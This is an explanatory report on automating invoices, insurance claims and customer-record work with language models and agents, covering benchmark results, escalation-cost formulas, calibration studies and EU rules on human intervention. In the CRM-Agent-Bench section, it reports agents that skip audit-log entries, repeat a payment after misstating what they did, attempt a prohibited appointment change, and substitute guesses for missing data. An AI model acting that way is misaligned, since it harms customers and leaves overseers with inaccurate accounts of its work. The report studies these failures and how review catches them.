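The ride-hailing company Uber has described how it handles invoices from suppliers. Suppose a cleaning company bills Uber $1,200 plus $120 tax. Before the bill arrives, an employee has created a purchase order, which records what Uber agreed to buy. This is the first human check, and it limits what the supplier can charge for.

The cleaning company emails a PDF. Software opens a ticket and turns the page into text, and OpenAI's GPT-4 picks out 15 to 20 values, such as the invoice number, date and total, as well as each line of the bill. Ordinary code then applies Uber's own rules. Checking the arithmetic at this point can catch some mistakes, but not a wrong date. If GPT-4 misreads the total as $1,820, for example, the total won't equal the net amount plus tax.

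A reviewer then sees the PDF next to the extracted values, with warnings about possible problems, and corrects or approves the values. This is the main check. The invoice then goes to the accounting system, where somebody has to approve it before Uber pays. That person probably considers whether Uber owes the money and doesn't reread every value. Auditors can still sample invoices after payment, but if they find an error, Uber has to ask for its money back.

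Somebody also has to decide which account to charge, a task called invoice coding. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), by an author who works with the software vendor PredictAP, describes how PredictAP sends an invoice to a reviewer when the model has low confidence in the supplier, the property or the account. The company retrains its models every day on reviewers' corrections, which saves people from fixing the same mistake repeatedly, but the author warns that a system that learns too quickly can pick up human errors. One reviewer's mistake could become the suggestion for every similar invoice the next day.

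Uber's system, like many in the published evidence on office work, is strictly speaking a fixed workflow and not an agent.

### What companies have published

Uber reports that its system gets 90% of values right overall and practically all of them right on 35% of invoices. Accuracy on the other 65% must therefore average about 85%, or two or three wrong values among the 15 to 20 on a typical invoice. If errors were spread evenly, only 12% to 21% of invoices would be free of errors. The actual share is 35%, so errors must cluster in certain invoices, presumably unusual or badly scanned ones, and a company could learn which suppliers' invoices need the closest attention.

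In the process Uber describes, people review every invoice, so none is completed without human help. Handling time still fell by 70% and costs by 25% to 30%. Uber plans full automation only for cases where accuracy has always been 100%. It doesn't report how many errors remain after review.

The Nordic insurer If has published more detailed but less flattering results. *AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (Khayatbashi, Sjölind and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,743 claims in one line of business over five months. GPT-4o read every claim to find those with a feature that needs special treatment (If keeps the feature confidential), while the company's claim handlers kept looking for it as before. The handlers reported the feature in 68 claims, and GPT-4o flagged it in 1,034.

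Specialist investigators opened only 26 cases, because If had too few of them for so many leads. Of the 26 cases, 18 had been found by both the handlers and the model, five by the model alone, and three by the handlers alone. The model gave people more work, and If concluded that it needed more investigators.

Most of the 1,034 flags were probably wrong. Experts at If found the number plausible, but the company had also estimated that handlers catch 70% of the claims with this feature. Since handlers reported 68, that estimate implies a total of only about 97. The model's test results also suggest many false alarms. On a balanced set of labelled claims, it caught 81% of those with the feature and wrongly flagged about one in five of the others. If it performed the same way on live claims, roughly 420 of its flags were right and 610 were wrong.

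False alarms matter less here because investigators filter them out, and the company, If, deliberately chose a model that would miss few cases. But a company that let the model act on its flags directly would first need people to check a random sample of those flags. Khayatbashi and colleagues report no such check.

The American insurer Lemonade has automated more than half of its claims and pays more than half instantly, according to Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary*. These figures come closer to measuring the share of work completed without a person, but speed is weak evidence of accuracy, and a customer who is overpaid has no reason to report it. Uber Freight, Uber's logistics business, says its move from human review of nearly every payment document to automatic approval frees 2,500 hours of its experts' time, but that figure doesn't measure how many approvals were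 right.

A manager needs to know both the share of documents processed without human help and the share of those that an audit later found to be wrong. Without the second figure, a company can raise the first by automatically approving more documents, whether they are right or not. Uber and If provide neither figure, and such figures seem to be scarce. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), which presents a prototype for reading medical records in insurance claims, still lists as future research both rigorous measurement of the savings and rules for when a case should go to an expert.

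### Approving some values automatically

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Singapore bank OCBC, measures this trade-off on public collections of documents. Two models read each document, and a separate program scored every value they extracted, based on whether the text was legible, whether the value was where such values normally appear on that kind of page, and whether the two models agreed. The program approved values that scored above a threshold, which the researchers set to keep the error rate among approved values below a chosen limit.

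| Documents | Approved with at most 5% wrong | At most 10% wrong | At most 20% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real invoices | 28% | 49% | 67% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68% | 72% | 82% |
| Advertising order forms | 41% | 71% | 84% |

The models' stated confidence was nearly useless for deciding which values to approve automatically. With a 10% limit on errors, only 0.1% to 7% of values qualified. One model confused an invoice's sender with its recipient and reported 95% confidence. Asking a model five times and measuring how often its answers agreed did not help either, because it often made the same mistake each time.

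The table shows the percentage of individual values approved, but an invoice can be paid without review only if all its values are approved. The real invoices had about ten values each. At the 10% limit, 49% of values were approved, so if each value had the same independent chance of approval, fewer than one invoice in a thousand would have all ten approved (0.49¹⁰). The true share is higher because approvals surely cluster on familiar layouts, but most invoices would probably still go to a reviewer, who would have about half as many values to check.

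A limit of 10% is also far too loose for payments. Jin and colleagues describe a single wrongly approved value as a critical error. However, they score strictly, marking an address with one extra word as wrong even though the supplier would still get paid. They also used small, cheap models that read only 52% to 64% of values correctly, and better models would presumably leave fewer errors to catch.

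Sending doubtful values to a person helps only if the person checks them properly. In research on accountants by Choi and Xie, reported by Stanford's business school, senior staff stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software had marked it as uncertain. If a company gives this checking to its least experienced employees, they may therefore approve values without much scrutiny.

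Models can do some of the checking. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), language models were more accurate than human reviewers at finding charges in lawyers' invoices that broke the client's billing rules. The reviewers took 194 to 316 seconds and cost more than $4 per invoice, while the models took as little as 3.6 seconds and cost at most $0.13. At that price, a company can afford to have a model recheck every invoice a person has approved.

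### Agents that change customer records

*CRM-Agent-Bench*, built at Salesforce, tests whether agents can carry out a whole transaction, which is harder than reading an invoice correctly. CRM stands for customer relationship management, the software in which companies keep their customer records. The test has 555 tasks in nine areas, including payments, travel, IT support and setting up new accounts. A language model plays the person making the request.

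An earlier test, *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), also used realistic business data and multi-turn conversations, and it separately scored whether agents refused to reveal confidential information. But it mostly graded whether the agent found the right answer, so an agent could do well without changing any records.

In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, each task has its own list of requirements. The agent may have to take certain steps, use the right details, follow a fixed order, leave the records in a certain state, tell the user certain things, and avoid prohibited actions. It passes only if it meets every requirement. An automated judge grades the agent's messages, and ordinary code checks everything else.

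The table shows six of the 16 models. The success rates in the second and third columns come from three runs of the whole test, and the remaining figures come from the first run.

| Model | Average success | Succeeded in all three runs | Payments | Customer support | Cost of 555 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% | 94.5% | 63.2% | $16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% | 93.2% | 65.6% | $191 |
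| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.7% | 73.7% | 95.9% | 61.6% | $107 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.1% | 70.6% | 94.5% | 60.0% | $5 |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 67.3% | 51.0% | 76.7% | 43.2% | $9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 63.1% | 52.4% | 65.8% | 32.0% | $2 |

The best model costs about three cents per task, so price is hardly an obstacle. Differences in reliability between types of work matter more. The stronger models complete well over 90% of payment tasks but fail more than a third of customer-support tasks, such as sorting out an urgent billing problem that the help pages don't cover. A company could reasonably give an agent payment tasks long before customer support.

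An agent's average can also stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 480 tasks in both the second and third runs, but its results differed on 30 tasks between the two.

### Errors that the reply doesn't reveal

In the first run, the judge accepted 5,592 replies from the 16 models. In 650 of these cases (about 12%), the agent had failed another requirement. The counts below overlap because one case can go wrong in several ways.

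| What went wrong behind an acceptable reply | Runs (of 650) |
| --- | --- |
| The agent left out a required step or did it too few times | 508 |
| It used wrong details in a step | 399 |
| It did the steps in the wrong order | 141 |
| It tried something prohibited | 95 |
| The final records were wrong | 44 |
| It changed a record it should have left alone | 3 |

Omissions are the most common failure, and they are hard to notice. In a separate set of runs, GPT-5.5 took a $40 card payment and a $60 PayPal payment, sent both receipts and credited the right number of loyalty points, but never entered either payment in the audit log. The customer would have been satisfied, and the company would have discovered the omission only when someone checked its payments against its records.

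Agents can also repeat a task they have already completed. A customer asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to charge $15.50 through PayPal, which should have earned 155 loyalty points. The agent did this correctly, but when the customer pressed it for timestamps and other details it didn't have, it wrongly claimed to have made up the result and carried out the whole checkout again. The customer ended up paying twice and had 310 points. The agent's messages still gave the right number of points for the purchase, so the judge accepted them, and only the check of the loyalty balance caught the error.

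The 650 failures would not all cost a company money. Some of the missing steps may be look-ups that made no difference, though the number of wrong final records is small partly because only 200 of the 555 tasks check them. The test also counts attempts that the company's systems would block. In one task, a user claims to have permission to move an appointment that belongs to another customer. Agents based on 13 of the 16 models tried to release the appointment, but a simple ownership check in the booking system blocked every attempt. Twelve of the 13 still gave the user an acceptable reply.

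The automatic checks can miss errors too. A person reviewed 16 selected runs without seeing the test's verdicts and agreed with the verdicts on 14. In the other two, the checks had accepted work that the reviewer rejected. In one of these, a replayed conversation, the agent charged a customer again after being asked only for a receipt. In the other, the researchers had deliberately added an extra $1 transfer.

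Other recorded runs help to explain how such errors start. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs in which three open-weight models worked with files, spreadsheets and databases. Four problems recurred:

- The models acted before looking, for example by guessing how a database was organised.
- When something they needed was missing, they substituted a plausible alternative.
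- Irrelevant data in the same folder or database misled them.
- On long tasks, they made malformed tool calls or got stuck repeating themselves.

The second kind of mistake is the most dangerous for office work. If an agent can't find the supplier "Northern Cleaning" and pays "Northern Cleaners" instead, the record looks normal, whereas it's obvious when an agent gets stuck. The models in Roig's study are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes, but Devanathan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol filled gaps with guesses in much the same way.

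### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on much larger pieces of work, using real projects that companies or individuals had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

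Progress has been very fast, so results from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The index is also a weak guide to how well agents do repetitive office work. An agent can fail most freelance projects and still process invoices well, because projects are usually longer and more varied. It can also produce an excellent report for a client and then leave one payment in fifty out of the audit log.

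A freelancer's client also compares the finished project with what they asked for and can send it back, whereas nobody checks each of 5,000 invoices that closely. Freelancers get a written brief, but much of what an invoice clerk needs to know, such as which property a repair belongs to, may exist only in old records or a colleague's memory.

In office work, the difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy matters a great deal. On 5,000 invoices a month, 99% accuracy means 50 wrong records, and 99.9% means five. An index of whole projects, each judged once, can't measure error rates that low.

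## Calculating when a person is needed

Whether 99% accuracy is good enough depends on the cost of an error and the cost of having a person do the work. A company that can estimate both costs, and the agent's chance of being right, can calculate which cases to escalate.

### The escalation rule

Suppose an error costs W, a worker costs L per case, and the agent is right with probability p. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it escalates, the cost is L, assuming for now that workers never make mistakes. The company should therefore escalate when

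(1 − p)W > L, which is the same as p < 1 − L/W

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimises the expected cost if the estimates of p are accurate.

If an error costs $50 and a worker costs $5, the threshold is 1 − 5/50, or 90%. The table applies it to 1,000 cases of three kinds.

| Cases | Chance that the agent is right | Cost if the agent keeps them | Cost if workers take them |
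| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 simple | 0.98 | $600 | $3,000 |
| 250 moderate | 0.92 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| 150 difficult | 0.60 | $3,000 | $750 |

The agent handles the 850 simple and moderate cases and makes about 32 errors (12 + 20). With the difficult cases escalated, the total cost is $2,350.

A company that knew only the agent's average accuracy would do much worse. The agent is right in 90.8% of the 1,000 cases, just above the threshold, so the company would let it handle all of them and pay $4,600. That is only $400 less than the $5,000 cost of using workers for every case, so nearly all of the saving comes from knowing which cases are difficult.

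If the company has overestimated the agent on moderate cases and its true success rate there is 0.87, keeping those cases costs 250 × 0.13 × $50 = $1,625, or $375 more than escalating them. That is only $1.50 per case, because 0.87 is close to the threshold, whereas mistaking a difficult case for a moderate one costs $15. For simple cases, a success rate of 0.93 instead of 0.98 would mean more errors, but the agent should still keep them. The company therefore needs its most accurate estimates for the kinds of cases near the threshold. Checking 500 moderate cases would give a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points either way.

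The cost of an error is usually harder to estimate, since it includes lost customers as well as refunds. In this example, the company should escalate the moderate cases too if an error costs more than $62.50.

The cost of an error also varies from case to case, so using one threshold for all cases is wasteful. If a worker costs $5 per case, the threshold is 50% for an error that costs $10 and 99.9% for one that costs $5,000. If an error costs less than $5, escalation is never worthwhile.

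### When workers make mistakes too

If workers get a share q of the escalated cases right, escalation costs L + (1 − q)W. The company should then escalate when

p < q − L/W

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives this threshold for an agent that hands its work to a stronger model, but the algebra is the same for a person. If workers are right 95% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 90% to 85%. The moderate cases, with a true success rate of 87%, are now above the threshold, so the agent should keep them instead of escalating them. Keeping them still costs $1,625, but escalating them now costs $1,875 because workers would get about 12 of the 250 wrong.

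The value of q should come from the cases that the company escalates, because workers who are right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on the difficult ones. In the example, escalating the difficult cases is worthwhile as long as workers get more than 70% of them right.

Shaikh shows that waiting to escalate can be worthwhile, because each further step gives more evidence of whether the agent will succeed. The analysis treats the penalty for escalating as fixed, which is reasonable when one model takes over from another. With customers, the penalty can rise quickly, since in the trial that Wang and colleagues studied, late takeovers went badly when customers were frustrated.

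### How eight models decide

A company can apply the rule in ordinary code or leave the decision to the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how models make that decision, using records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose to act on it or escalate. The prompt usually included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved.

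The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which by this estimate would usually escalate even if their answers were certain to be right. The threshold did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5-mini's was much lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano (91%), but the larger of two Qwen3.5 models had the higher threshold (81% against 56%).

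None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts in these runs gave no costs. But a company could see far fewer escalations just by replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, without having decided to escalate less.

The researchers estimated each model's confidence by removing the hint and working backwards from how often the model escalated. By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average implied accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average (80% against 78%), but its implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. Because the method is indirect, a model that escalates more when the prompt contains less information would look less confident than it is.

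The next table shows how often two of the models chose correctly between acting and escalating when an error counted as four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the threshold at 75%.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the cost ratio in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

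DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got better results by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model was right almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in its training. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it then made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned the escalation rule, which a company could write in one line of code, but not how likely it was to be right.

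### Tests of newer models

Most of the models in that study were small or old even when it appeared in April 2026. Mixtral 8x7B dates from 2023, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini are the small versions of GPT-5. The larger Qwen3.5 model was an exception.

Newer models are more accurate, but they aren't reliably better at deciding when not to answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse to answer because the information is missing or contradictory. Each wrong answer had its own penalty. Language models set these penalties by repeatedly picking the most and least harmful of four failures, and people checked a selection.

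A user who is refused gets no answer, so the rule includes the benefit of a correct one. If that benefit is 1, a wrong answer has a penalty of W, and a needless refusal has a penalty of C, the model should answer when its probability of being correct, p, satisfies p ≥ (W − C)/(1 + W).

GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, while GPT-5 refused 80%, and its overall score, which accounts for the cost of errors, was slightly lower than GPT-5's. More reasoning similarly raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on answerable questions from 61% to 77% but lowered its correct refusals from 79% to 63%. With more reasoning, Luna's overall score rose a little, while that of another model, MiMo V2.5, fell. Half of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable, a share few companies see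 in their own requests, so it exaggerates how much the drop in correct refusals matters in customer service.

Telling a model which threshold to use may have little effect. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of four small open models on trivia questions. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was right.

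Moon also cites a test in which four frontier models declined more questions as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, they would have scored better by declining every question.

A more dependable approach is to apply the threshold outside the model, after adjusting the model's confidence to match its past results. This guarantees that raising the threshold never reduces the number of escalations. But when Moon based the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the results at a 75% threshold were worse than those from the simple "I abstain" line. A company should therefore base the adjustment on its own cases and redo it when the mix of cases changes.

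Agents can be more overconfident than models that answer a single question. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of tasks. Estimates that agents gave before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates they gave afterwards, although the differences were not always significant. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search makes agents more overconfident, while tools for running code make them less so. Searching help pages may also make customer-service agents more overconfident.

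### How much review a target requires

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turned confidence into an amount of human work. They gave 16 agents 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold below which a clinician would review the verdict, and tested it on the other half. If the agent keeps a share c of the cases and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share q of the rest right, then

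reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × q

No clinicians took part, so the researchers assumed that q was 90%. The table shows the review needed to demonstrate 76% reliability.

| Agent's model | Right without review | Discrimination | Share sent for review | Lowest q that would suffice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 21% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 22% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 30% | 68% |
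| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1% | 0.64 | 33% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 76% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence predicts its mistakes less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the target without sending every case to a clinician.

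These results are discouraging for such a low target. By the formula above, about 16% of the verdicts Claude Sonnet 5 issued without review were wrong. At a target of 85%, every agent needed review on more than 90% of cases, mostly because of the study's assumptions. The researchers added a five-point safety margin when choosing thresholds, which raised the 85% target to 90%, the same as the reviewers' assumed success rate. An agent less accurate than its reviewers can reach 90% only if they review nearly every case. A company with better reviewers or easier cases would need much less review.

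### Showing that serious errors are rare

A company that lets its agent act alone still has to check that serious errors are as rare as it believes. If the true rate of serious errors is r, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, so a company that finds no serious errors in n conversations can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the limit when an error costs $5,000 and a worker costs $5 per conversation, the company needs to review about 3,000 conversations and find no serious errors.

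A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true rate of serious errors is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 reviews without one. After one serious error, the company needs about 4,700 reviews in total, with no more serious errors, to support the same claim.

Reviewing 3,000 conversations at five minutes each takes 250 hours. A shop with 2,000 contacts a month would have to review every conversation for six weeks to reach that number. Automated judges can help find suspicious conversations, but Nubank's disagreed with human analysts far too often to be used to certify a rate of 1 in 1,000.

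The sample must be a random selection of the conversations that the agent finished alone. Reading only complaints would miss errors that customers never noticed. Several runs of one case also provide less evidence than the same number of different cases, so Chatrath and colleagues don't count them as separate cases. They also group cases that share a customer or an account.

The count applies only to the agent that produced the conversations. A new model can change behaviour that nobody thought to test, as when Nubank's agent stopped looking up customers' data after a switch to GPT-5. A new refund policy can make a previously correct answer wrong. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require new runs after any material change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases. If only the target or the cost of review changes, a company can recalculate from its old records. If the definition of success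 changes, it can regrade the old conversations, provided they contain everything the new definition requires.

Applied strictly, this would require a lot of reviewing. Nubank developed ten versions of its card delivery agent in 212 days, and 3,000 reviews of each would have meant 30,000 in seven months. A company could reasonably keep some of its old evidence after a small change, such as new wording for opening hours, but it would be relying on its own judgement that the change doesn't affect refunds. It could need fewer reviews by releasing changes to the riskiest actions less often, or by limiting what those actions can do so that a serious error can't happen.

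### Whether reviewers catch errors

These calculations assume that reviewers notice every serious error in the work they review. If they notice only 70% of them, a company needs about 4,300 clean reviews instead of 3,000 to support the same claim.

Reviewers probably don't notice everything. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used websites. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In ten of twelve attempts, the person and the agent together reached the wrong answer. In another task, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed this, although the basket on screen held two.

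The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A new group of 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's method was reasonable. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were so few participants.

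*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though they caught far more defects on some than on others. A reviewer's confidence therefore can't replace measuring how many errors they catch.

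Reviewers may also get worse at checking over time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who trust automated output stop forming their own view of the task, and that repeated requests for approval turn checking into a reflex. Eventually they may lose the skill to check. The paper presents a framework based on earlier research and doesn't measure how quickly these changes happen in customer service.

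*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reading its output, so they need to supervise it while it works. This is persuasive for long and varied tasks, but checking whether a $54 refund went to the right card is much easier than checking a program. A reviewer should catch most refund mistakes with the order record open, but may catch very few from the agent's message alone.

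A company can plant known errors among the cases its reviewers check, measure what share they catch, and use the result to decide which cases are worth reviewing. Suppose that in the earlier example a quick check of the agent's proposed action costs $2 and catches 70% of errors, which take no extra time to correct. For a moderate case, the check prevents 0.7 × 0.08 × $50 = $2.80 of expected loss, which is more than it costs. For a simple case it prevents only $0.70, so the agent should act alone. For a difficult case, the check misses so many errors that giving the whole case to a worker who is right 95% of the time is slightly cheaper. If reviewers caught fewer than half of the errors, checking moderate cases would cost more than it saved.

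### Customers entitled to a person

Some customers want a person even when the agent would almost certainly get the answer right. If customers ask for a worker in 5% of the 850 cases the agent keeps, the company has about 43 escalations on top of the 150 difficult cases. It could refuse these requests, but then it would have to count the customers it loses as part of the cost.

European Union law often requires companies that sell financial services online to let customers deal with a person. The requirement comes from Directive 2023/2673, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2011/83/EU* (2023). It entered into force in December 2023, and its rules apply from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Member states must write the rules into national law, which Ireland did in 2026, according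 to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026).

Before signing a contract, a consumer dealing with a chatbot or similar online tool has the right to human intervention on request, free of charge and during the company's business hours. After the contract is signed, the right applies only "in justified cases", such as a renewal or major difficulties for the consumer, and it should not place an undue burden on the company.

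The right covers banking, credit, insurance, personal pensions, investments and payments, but only for consumers whose contracts are made at a distance. Someone seeking a refund from an online shop can't rely on it. A bank customer asking about the delivery of a new card already has a contract, so they would need a justified case. If another EU law has its own rules on explaining a product to the customer, as with mortgages, investments and insurance, those rules normally apply instead.

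Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* lists other EU laws that give people related rights. The Consumer Credit Directive also guarantees human intervention when a consumer deals with a chatbot, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts certain automated decisions about people.

None of these rights depends on how accurate the agent is. Directive 2023/2673 also requires the person to speak the language the company used for its pre-contract information. A lender that sells in six languages needs staff who can cover all six during business hours, even if only a few customers a day ask for a person.
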